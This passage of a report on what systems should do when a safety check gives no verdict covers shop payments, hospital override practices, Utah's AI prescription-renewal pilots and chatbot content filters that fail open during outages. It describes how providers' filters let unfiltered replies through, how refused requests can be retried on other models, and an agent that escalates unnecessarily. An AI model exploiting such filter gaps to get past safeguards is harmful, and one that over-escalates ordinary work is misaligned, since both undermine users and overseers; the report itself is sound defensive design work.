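Suppose the shop's agent also pays suppliers, makes small card purchases and invests spare cash through a broker. In the table, "law" means a binding duty, and "inference" means a recommendation that isn't based on a specific legal duty. The duties on share orders apply to the broker or investment firm, not the shop.

| Action | If there is no verdict | Who may bypass | Basis |
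|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment's status | Allow, read-only | No bypass needed | Inference |
| Refund $40 to the account on file | Hold and queue | A refunds supervisor, for one refund | Inference |
| Pay a known supplier | Hold; alert staff before the due date | The payments manager, for one invoice | Inference |
| Pay a new or changed bank account | Hold | Nobody; an employee can pay by hand after calling a known number | Inference |
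| Pay anyone without a sanctions result | Hold | Nobody; a compliance officer may clear a false match | The ban on paying listed parties is law; the hold is inference |
| Make a small card purchase when the issuing bank can't be reached | The network may approve it within the bank's limits | The issuing bank sets the limits beforehand | Network rules and contract, not law |
| Spend under a mandate when the running total is unavailable | Decline | Nobody; the user can approve a new purchase directly | Inference |
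| Buy shares | Block | Nobody may skip the check; in the EU, a designated person may release one blocked order after risk managers verify it | The pre-trade check and the EU override are law; blocking during an outage is inference |
| Sell shares the agent already holds | Use the backup checker; block if that is down too | As for buying shares | The check is law; the backup is inference |
| Cancel an unfilled buy order | Allow | No bypass needed | The ability to cancel at once is law in the EU; allowing it without a verdict is inference |

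## Medicine: emergency access and the harm of delay

A share order that waits an hour usually costs its owner little, but a patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes. If a drug cabinet stays locked because the pharmacy's computer is down, the delay can injure that patient, just as a wrong dose can. Missing information is also dangerous, because a doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's record may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

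In the break-even rule, c, the loss from holding an action, can therefore be as large as L, the loss from a harmful one, so hospitals seldom rely on a check that nobody can override. Usually the system blocks the action, an identified clinician can override the block at once, and someone reviews the override later. This works only if overrides are rare enough to review and give no more access than the emergency requires, and hospitals have found both conditions hard to meet.

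### Breaking the glass

Hospital record systems often limit staff to the records of patients they are treating. A doctor who urgently needs another patient's record can use break-glass access, named after the glass pane broken to reach a fire alarm. The doctor states a reason, and the system opens the record immediately and logs the event. A privacy officer reviews the access afterwards.

American law requires hospitals to plan for such emergencies. Under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency are "required" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Hospitals have more discretion over automatic logoff, which ends an idle session. It is only "addressable", so a hospital can document why it isn't reasonable and use an alternative.

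The emergency provision doesn't specify who may use the procedure or how soon someone must review each use. A separate standard requires organisations to record and examine activity in their systems.

Compliancy Group's *Emergency Access Procedures Under the HIPAA Security Rule*, a guide from a compliance vendor, equates emergency access procedures with "breaking the glass" and gives power cuts and cyberattacks as examples of emergencies. An override button won't help if the record system is down, so a hospital also needs a copy of essential records, such as allergies and current drugs, on paper or on a separate computer.

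When staff use emergency access too often, reviewing it later becomes meaningless. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, 2006) examined a month of logs from Norwegian hospitals and found that staff had used the emergency route for about half of the patients whose records they opened. Nobody can investigate that many entries, so an employee who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity would be hard to find. The ordinary permissions were evidently too narrow for how staff worked.

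An AI agent that summarises records should not be able to grant itself break-the-glass emergency access. A clinician can use that access for one patient and let the agent read the record for a limited time. HIPAA requires a unique name or number for each user. The agent should also have its own, so that a reviewer can tell what the doctor opened from what the agent opened.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

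An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump compares the programmed rate with a drug library, the hospital's own list of drugs and dose limits. Suppose the library gives a drug a soft limit of 10 millilitres an hour and a hard limit of 25. If a nurse means to enter 5 but types 50, the pump will not accept the rate. If the nurse enters 12, the pump only shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the rate and continue. The soft limit allows for very sick patients, who sometimes need unusual doses.

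Clinicians can bypass even the hard limit. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, a clinician who reaches a hard limit must either reprogram the infusion or stop using the safety software. Without the software, the pump runs in a basic mode that Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes as "void of any safety features". The center aims to run more than 95% of infusions through the drug library.

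*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that nurses bypassed the pumps' drug library by using basic mode for 11% to 16% of infusions. Staff said the library offered too few of the fluids the unit used. Many of these bypasses therefore came from gaps in the rules, and adding the missing fluids would do more good than another reminder to use the library.

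Studies differ on how much harm the pumps prevent. The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a two-year study in adult intensive care that credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe. Counts like this can overstate the benefit, because a nurse might have noticed some of the errors without an alert.

*Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a much less favourable result from Husch and colleagues, who surveyed infusions across a hospital that used ordinary pumps. They found 37 infusions with the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. A stand-alone pump doesn't have the doctor's order. If the order is for a rate of 5 and the nurse enters 8, both rates can be within the limits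 for that drug. Connecting the pump to the prescribing system makes it possible to compare the entered rate with the order.

The best evidence of the overall effect comes from *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (Rothschild et al., 2005), which switched the pumps' safety software on and off in alternating periods. Serious errors didn't fall significantly when the software was on, probably in part because nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions. The pumps seem good at catching tenfold typing errors when staff use the library, but these are a small share of all infusion errors.

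Hospitals can test limits before nurses have to work with them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes 226 test programmings for two imaginary newborns weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. The researchers based the errors on real incident reports and included rates two, five and ten times too high, as well as rates swapped between drugs. Correctly programmed rates set off no alerts. The shop could test its gateway's soft limits the same way, with both honest and fraudulent refunds.

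### Cabinets that open before the pharmacist answers

Nearly all American hospitals keep drugs on the wards in automated cabinets. In a national survey cited by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 97.1% of pharmacy directors reported using them. A cabinet connected to the pharmacy's system normally shows a nurse only the drugs that a pharmacist has reviewed for that patient. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the pharmacist has reviewed it.

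The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires a pharmacist's review except in certain cases, such as when delay would harm the patient. Another exception applies when a doctor or similar practitioner controls the whole process from order to injection, since the prescriber is then present to notice a mistake. Emergency departments put certain drugs on permanent override. Staff can then take those drugs for any patient at any time without a written order, according to *Medication overrides pose much higher level of risk*.

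The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that studies drug errors, wants hospitals to limit overrides. In *Safe Medication Practices* (2007), its Canadian sister organisation recommended restricting or eliminating the override except when the computer system is down. It also recommended that hospitals approve a limited list of drugs that staff can take without review, taking into account how urgently patients need them. Several hospitals could reduce overrides at night by sharing a pharmacist who reviews orders remotely.

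*Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, by Said, Joosub and colleagues, notes that there is no national standard for an acceptable override rate. Vanderbilt University Medical Center now limits overrides to urgent cases or direct supervision by a licensed practitioner, but its benchmark for the rate is "undefined, keep as low as possible". A single number would be a poor guide because a trauma unit will need more overrides than a rehabilitation ward. A hospital could instead review a sample of its overrides to judge whether waiting for the pharmacist would have harmed the patient.

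### The Vanderbilt error

On 26 December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt was about to have a scan and asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered 2 milligrams of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes how a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, looked for Versed in the patient's profile and couldn't find it, probably because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name. She used the override, typed "VE" while talking to a trainee, and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient stopped breathing and later died.

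The pharmacist had approved the right drug ten minutes before the override, so the nurse's only problem was that she couldn't find it. The override gave her access to far more drugs than she needed, including one that no doctor had ordered for this patient. A cabinet that recognised both of the drug's names would have made the override unnecessary.

In another column on the case, Patient Safety Solutions criticises the cabinet's vague warning and the lack of an independent second check. ISMP has recommended since 2019 that staff type at least five letters of a drug's name, and a search for "VERSE" cannot match vecuronium. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, the two main manufacturers have added a five-letter search, but hospitals must switch it on themselves.

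Vaught argued in her defence that overrides had become routine. According to *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* in Becker's Hospital Review, she said that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use them that December to get round delays and technical faults while it overhauled its systems. Prosecutors called her override reckless, while some experts said that nurses at many hospitals use overrides daily. At her trial, the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017 but that staff had fixed them weeks before the error.

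The faults were real, but the claim that the hospital instructed nurses to use overrides rests on Vaught's account. Both sides could be right about the timing if nurses learned to use the override while the system was unreliable and kept using it after the repair. A time limit on the wider override would have forced staff back to the normal route once the faults were fixed.

A jury convicted Vaught in March 2022 of gross neglect of an impaired adult and negligent homicide. ISMP had objected to the prosecution and called for a system-level response. Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Worker's Worst Fear* (2022) discusses the fear the case caused among health workers. This fear matters for any rule that relies on later review, because staff who expect prosecution have a reason to hide their mistakes.

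### Warnings that prescribers dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions between drugs and doses that are too high for a patient's kidneys. Most of these warnings are soft limits. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies, in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

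A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean doctors are careless. Karen Nanji and colleagues analysed about 157,000 alerts in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014) and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides.

| Warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose and kidney function | 78% | 12% |
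| All types | 53% | 53% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and almost never right to override the kidney ones. The hospital should therefore remove many of the allergy warnings and make the kidney warnings harder to dismiss. The override rate alone would not have shown the difference between the two, just as the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't show how many of the commands were safe.

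Sorting drug interaction warnings by severity can make doctors more likely to heed them. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same set of warnings. The first blocked the most dangerous combinations, asked for a reason for moderate ones and displayed the mildest without interrupting the doctor. The second displayed all warnings alike. Doctors heeded 29% of the warnings that interrupted them at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They heeded all of the most severe warnings at the first hospital, compared with 34% at the second, but the block left them no choice. The result for moderate warnings is more informative because doctors could still override them. They heeded 29% of these with the tiers and 10% without.

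But blocking a dangerous drug combination can also hurt patients. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Brian Strom and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial of an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can raise its effect to dangerous levels. Clinicians who got the alert, which was very hard to override, dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. The alert was a success if judged only by the orders it prevented, so a hospital that adds a hard limit should count delayed treatments as well as blocked errors.

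### Utah's renewal agent

In Utah, an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests under an agreement that temporarily suspends some state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the agent to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose.

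Utah argues for the pilot on the grounds that delay causes harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, since people also miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

The pilot covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. The memorandum also proposed extra questions before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. For example, the agent must pass the request to a physician if a patient reports unusual bruising or a planned operation. The memorandum proposed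 a recent blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone, so the original list evidently did not exclude every drug that needs monitoring.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists general reasons for handing over to a person, including a worsening condition, a mismatch in the patient's identity or record, and any safety concern. A patient can also ask for a person without giving a reason. The office says the company gains nothing by escalating less often, which is a sensible precaution against the pressure to complete the task.

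In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The state originally planned to end this phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 in each group of drugs, as well as state approval. That is still a small sample for detecting rare errors. If 1.2% of renewals in a group were seriously wrong, 250 renewals would include no serious errors about 5% of the time.

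TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. So for every 1,000 requests, physicians disagreed with about 65 renewal recommendations and considered about 87 escalations unnecessary.

The disagreements may not all be errors by the agent. Slides by Boyd, the office's director, indicate that clinicians agree with the agent about as often as they agree with each other, and that it tends to be overcautious. An earlier update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most and recorded no serious safety incidents. But a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so this record doesn't show what the agent would do alone.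 Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

Another pilot has a stricter test. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric prescriptions and must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the agent's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, and Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds.

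Few studies test how well a clinical agent escalates. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which tested diagnosis and treatment, not renewals. *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Elahe Vedadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice; a physician must approve its plan first. In simulated consultations, the system took better histories and proposed better plans than clinicians working under the same restriction. Every case went to a physician, so the study doesn't show whether the system could choose which cases to hand over.

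### What regulators have said

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but now consults a working group from the board on new proposals.

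The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has not intervened. In January it said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. For now, the rules on when the agent must stop come mainly from its contract with Utah. An agent that controlled an infusion pump would be in a different position, because the FDA already regulates pumps as medical devices.

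Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026, and the amount of review varies with the possible harm. In one, Nolla Health's agent prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards. After that, they check at least 10% each month. The likely side effects are redness and peeling, so late review can still limit the harm. Late review would be a poor safeguard for a blood thinner, because a patient could bleed before anyone reviewed the prescription.

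### When the interaction checker is down

August AI, another of the new renewal pilots, screens each request for interactions with the patient's other drugs, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If the screening service fails, a renewal agent and an agent that adjusts a hospital infusion should both hold their next action, but the results for the patient are very different.

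| | Renewal agent | Dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Renew a drug for 90 days | Change the rate of a running infusion |
| If there is no verdict | Hold the renewal and refer urgent cases | Keep the last approved rate and sound an alarm |
| Who takes over | A pharmacist or physician, before the tablets run out | The patient's nurse, within minutes |
| Main danger | The patient misses doses | The old rate no longer suits the patient |

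For the renewal agent, the harm from holding a request depends on how many tablets the patient has left. A four-hour outage does not harm someone with ten days' supply. If the agent receives 1,000 requests a day, about 167 arrive in four hours. If 3% of those patients have run out, about five need a person to handle their request that day. The agent should ask every patient about their remaining supply and refer those who are nearly out to a person.

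Doctronic's agreement is weak on this point. If the agent can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it declines and offers an email address for technical support, which doesn't help a patient who has just run out of tablets. The state's more recent list of escalation triggers includes identity mismatches, so the company may now hand these cases to a person.

Utah already has a better fallback. A pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval if the patient is currently taking it and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill is limited to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Treatment can then continue when the prescriber can't be reached, and a pharmacist who can question the patient makes the decision. The pharmacist may also have separate software for checking drug interactions. If it uses the same database as the agent's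 checker, one fault could disable both, and the pharmacist would have to look up the combination by hand.

When the dosing agent is blocked from making a change, the drug keeps flowing at its present rate. This is usually right for norepinephrine, which keeps up the blood pressure of very ill patients and wears off within minutes. The pump must not stop because a verdict is missing. Expiring permissions are useful for a sub-agent with database access, but one that also switched off this infusion when it expired could kill the patient. Only the permission to change the rate should expire, and the infusion should continue.

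The last approved rate isn't safe indefinitely, though. A patient on an opioid may start to breathe too slowly, and one on insulin may stop eating. A lower rate is safer for both patients but dangerous for the one on norepinephrine. So the hospital must decide for each drug which changes the agent may make without a verdict from the checker, and how long the old rate may run before a nurse must confirm it. The pump's hard limits should stay in force throughout. A nurse must also be able to change or stop the infusion by hand without waiting for the checker.

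Automated insulin pumps already work in a similar way. They adjust the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If they lose the signal for long enough, they typically go back to a background rate that the patient and doctor set in advance. The pump also alerts the patient, who can measure their glucose with a finger-prick test and decide what to do.

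## Conversation: when an unchecked reply may be sent

An unchecked chat reply is usually less dangerous than an unchecked change to a drug dose. Many chat services run a content filter, a classifier model that checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply for harmful text. When the filter is down, some large providers send the reply anyway.

A company can defend sending unchecked replies when its filter fails because most messages are harmless, so users nearly always get the reply they would have got with the filter working. Developers also train chat models to decline dangerous requests, so the filter is rarely the only protection. Blocking affects every user at once, and people notice even a few seconds' delay in a conversation. If an unchecked reply is rude or wrong, the company can usually correct it in the next message. In the break-even rule, p and L are both small, so even a little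 harm from delay favours failing open.

But even a small share of messages can involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a service that handles a million messages an hour would receive about 500 such messages during a one-hour outage.

### Replies that should wait for a check

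Some replies can do serious harm that a later correction won't undo. The last column is a recommendation, not a legal duty.

| Conversation | Danger of an unchecked reply | If there is no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions self-harm | It could contribute to a death | Show fixed crisis information and offer a person |
| The user is or may be a child | Sexual or manipulative text can do lasting harm | Use prewritten replies only |
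| The user asks about making weapons | One useful answer could help injure many people | Block |
| The reply contains private data | The recipient can copy it | Block, or answer without the data |
| The reply promises something | The company may have to keep the promise | Use approved wording |
| The reply triggers a tool | The effect reaches beyond the chat | Hold the tool call |

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which was against the airline's policy. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay him about C$812.

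These exceptions are hard to apply during an outage, because the broken filter may be the only component that can recognise the topic. The operator must then rely on facts it already has, such as the purpose of the product, the user's age and any earlier warning in the conversation. For example, a shop's chatbot could fail open by default, but a homework helper for children should not.

### What providers do when the filter is down

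Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. If its content filter is down or can't finish in time, a request "still completes without content filtering", according to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft described the same behaviour in its November 2025 documentation for a related service.

A caller can easily miss that a reply was not filtered, because it arrives with an HTTP success code and a normal finish reason, just like a reply that passed the filter. An unfiltered reply has an error object in its "content_filter_results" field, with the message "The contents are not filtered", and Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

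The field's name can also cause a mistake. The November 2025 documentation called it "content_filter_result", but henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, posted a response on Microsoft's forum that also contained "content_filter_results". A program that looked only at the plural field would have found no error, because that field was empty and the error was in the singular one. The filter had checked the user's message normally, and none of the forum replies established why it had not checked the output. A cautious caller should look for an error in both fields. If its version of the service normally returns a result for each category of harm, it should also treat a missing result as no verdict.

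Google's screening service, Model Armor, also fails open when used with Gemini models on Google's agent platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Some configuration mistakes instead cause the request to fail, such as sending it to a region that lacks the operator's template of filter settings.

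Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, points out in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal reply doesn't prove that screening took place. It advises operators to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

Cloudflare lets operators set each category of harm to "block", "flag" or "ignore". According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, as updated in August 2026, its gateway blocks a request during an outage if the operator has set at least one category to "block". If categories are only set to "flag", the request goes ahead, which is sensible because a flag would not have stopped the message even with the filter working. But the blocking rule applies to the whole request, so if an operator blocks only the weapons category, an outage also stops harmless questions, such as those about opening hours.

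OpenAI's Guardrails is a library that developers can add to their own applications. In the terms used here, it fails open by default, although OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the default "fail-safe mode". If a check can't run, the library continues and reports that the check found nothing, which hides the missing verdict much as Gemini CLI's policy enforcer does. A stricter setting, "fail-secure mode", raises an error instead.

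| Service | Default when the check can't run | What a cautious operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Sends the reply unfiltered | Look for the error object and hold the reply |
| Model Armor on Google's agent platform | Continues without screening | Log skipped checks, or call Model Armor from its own gateway |
| Cloudflare's gateway | Blocks if any category is set to "block"; lets flag-only requests through | Set the serious categories to "block" |
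| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Continues as if the check had passed | Turn on fail-secure mode |

The default response to a checker error depends on the integration as well as the checker. When LiteLLM calls the same Model Armor service to scan an attachment and gets an error, it blocks the request by default. An operator who switches integrations could therefore change what happens during an outage without changing the filter.

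### Text that appears before the check has finished

Chat models write a reply a few characters at a time, and most chat applications stream it, displaying each piece as it arrives. An output filter needs enough text to assess, so it always lags behind the model. If the application displays text before the filter has checked it, the user may read something harmful before the filter flags it.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to check a reply as it streams. By default, Azure collects a chunk of text, checks it and then releases it. With the "asynchronous filter", Azure sends text immediately and checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees that Azure will signal the violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers add further controls, such as removing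 text already on the screen. In its example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the blocked range is nearly 1,000 characters long.

When Microsoft introduced this mode in 2023, it required customers to apply and limited approval to trusted ones. All customers can now use it.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* documents the same choice for Amazon's Bedrock service, which by default checks text before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number, because it may already be on the screen.

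To compare the delays, suppose the model writes 200 characters a second and a reply is 1,200 characters long, or about 200 words. Suppose also that each check takes half a second, about what Cloudflare reports for its own filter.

| Method | First text appears | Reply complete | What the user may see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer the whole reply | 6.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds | Nothing |
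| Check chunks of 200 characters | 1.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Check chunks of 50 characters | 0.75 seconds | 6.5 seconds, if checks overlap | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Show at once and retract | Almost at once | 6 seconds | Up to about 1,000 characters of harmful text |

If a harmful passage began 400 characters into this reply, the last method could display the remaining 800 before the block arrived. The application could then delete the text from the screen, but the user might already have read it or taken a screenshot. A voice assistant can't delete a harmful passage after speaking it, because the user has already heard it.

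Smaller chunks let the user see the first words sooner but require more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters for its agents. At that size the example needs 24 checks, and if the gateway runs them one at a time, the reply takes over 12 seconds. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* lets gateway operators choose how many tokens (short pieces of text) to collect before each check. Each check should also cover the earlier text, because dangerous instructions can look harmless in pieces.

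Some gateways don't enforce output checks on streams. On one of Cloudflare's two routes, the filter evaluates a streamed reply and logs the result, but the user receives everything. On the other route, Cloudflare buffers the full reply and delivers it in one piece. A developer who switches to the first route to get text sooner could lose enforcement of the check.

The filter can also fail halfway through a reply. If the filter checks replies in chunks, the gateway should withhold the remaining text and add a fixed sentence explaining that the reply is incomplete. Retracting the earlier chunks would gain little, since the filter has already approved them.

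Checks on the user's message cause less delay because they can run while the model is writing. OpenAI's library has an input stage that works this way. But the model may propose a tool call before the check finishes, so the gateway should hold the call until it has the result.

### Between sending and blocking

An operator has several options during an outage besides sending an unchecked reply or showing an error. A fixed reply, which someone at the company wrote and approved in advance, needs no filter. It works for common questions such as opening hours, but quickly frustrates a customer with an unusual problem.

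Switching to a more restricted model lets more of the conversation continue. The shop could use a small model that can only choose among approved answers. A general-purpose backup model would still produce unchecked text, so switching helps only if the replacement can do less harm or has its own working filter.

Anthropic documents a fallback for a related situation, where the filter works and intervenes. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. The developer then receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and the policy area concerned, and can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that developers can have the service retry automatically, using models that Anthropic recommends or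 ones they name.

The UK government's AI Security Institute supports this feature in its testing software. Developers can list up to three fallback models, which the service tries in order, but each must be on Anthropic's list of permitted targets. For Claude Fable 5, that list contained only Claude Opus 4.8. If every model declines, the developer receives the final refusal.

Only a classifier's refusal triggers this fallback, so it doesn't cover a missing verdict, but it does mean the conversation can continue after a denial. Anthropic's limit on which models may receive the retry matters because an operator who could retry a refused request on any model might find the one with the weakest safeguards.

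Removing the chatbot's tools is the best option when its replies are low-risk but its actions aren't. The chatbot can still explain the returns policy, while the gateway blocks any changes. Handing the conversation to a person suits cases that need judgement, as long as someone is available. At 3 a.m., "an agent will be with you shortly" may be false, so the chatbot should say when staff will be back.

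### A distressed user and an error message

If someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking of hurting themselves and Azure's filter blocks the message, the application receives an error. In the example henry_coding101 posted, the error text included "Please modify your prompt and retry". If the application displayed that text, a person in danger would see an instruction to rephrase their message.

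Blocking the message can also prevent the chatbot from helping. Elhanafy (2025), a developer using Azure, wanted an agent to detect signs of self-harm and follow a set procedure. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level, the agent sometimes failed to call a tool as instructed, or the run ended incomplete.

The application should therefore catch the error before the user sees it. Azure's error can include a result for each category, so the application can detect that the self-harm filter caused the block. It can show a short, kind message with the number of a local crisis line (988 in the United States), advice to call emergency services if the danger is immediate, and a way to reach a person. Developers should store this message in the application so that it still appears when the model and the filter are both down.

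If the filter is down, a simple list of words and phrases can trigger the crisis message. The list will produce false alarms, but an unneeded crisis number does little harm. It will also miss people who use other words. henry_coding101 was building such a list because the filter didn't recognise a Cantonese term for self-harm. The unfiltered reply in that example wrongly said the term meant clapping. A permanent link to crisis help would still be available to users whose words neither the filter nor the list recognises.

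### Duties for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, such as the shop's refund agent.

An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

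New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also require a protocol for users at risk. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws sets a specific rule for an unavailable filter. Under California's wording, if the whole protocol depends on one classifier, a court could decide that the operator wasn't maintaining the protocol while the classifier was down. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard may leave more room for a brief failure. In either state, an operator with a backup detector and stored crisis information would have a stronger defence than one that let the chatbot continue unchecked.

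### The cost of false blocks

A stricter filter also blocks harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters aimed mainly at questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and required 23.7% more computation. A redesigned version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

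For a service that sends a million replies a day, these rates mean about 3,800 blocks a day with the older filter and 500 with the newer one, nearly all presumably of harmless requests. If the filter is also down 0.1% of the time and the service fails closed, outages block another 1,000 replies a day on average. That would add about a quarter to the older filter's false blocks but would be twice the number the newer filter causes by mistake, so uptime matters more to honest users as filters become more accurate.

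Broader filters probably make more mistakes. Cloudflare's gateway uses Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024 and which had a false-alarm rate of 4% on Meta's own test set. The rate in use should be lower, because test sets contain far more borderline text than ordinary chat does. But an average over all users would hide how heavily false blocks fall on people whose work involves alarming words, such as a psychiatrist dictating that a patient has "no self-injury intentions".

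### The refund agent keeps talking

Suppose the shop's content filter and the checker for its tool calls both go down, and a customer asks for the $40 refund on order 1182. The gateway can let the chat continue while it blocks the refund tool. Similarly, when a tool check finds a violation, OpenAI's library by default blocks the call and lets the agent explain the problem to the user. For an outage, the shop would have to turn on fail-secure mode and write code that catches the resulting error and queues the refund. An uncaught error could end the whole conversation.

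A model that has lost its refund tool may still generate a message that says the refund was paid or promises the money by Friday. The shop should therefore have ordinary code write the status message from the queue: "We have recorded your request for $40. We have not paid it yet." The agent can answer other questions freely, using public information and this customer's own order. Once the checker recovers and the gateway has a verdict, the same code tells the customer whether the shop has sent the money.

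## Vehicles, robots and plants: when stopping is itself dangerous

Little changes for the shop or the customer while a refund waits in a queue, but a moving machine keeps moving while a check runs. A car at 70 mph covers about 11 metres in the 358 milliseconds that the language model in *Governed MCP* takes to evaluate one tool call. If the gateway holds a request to brake, the car keeps its speed.

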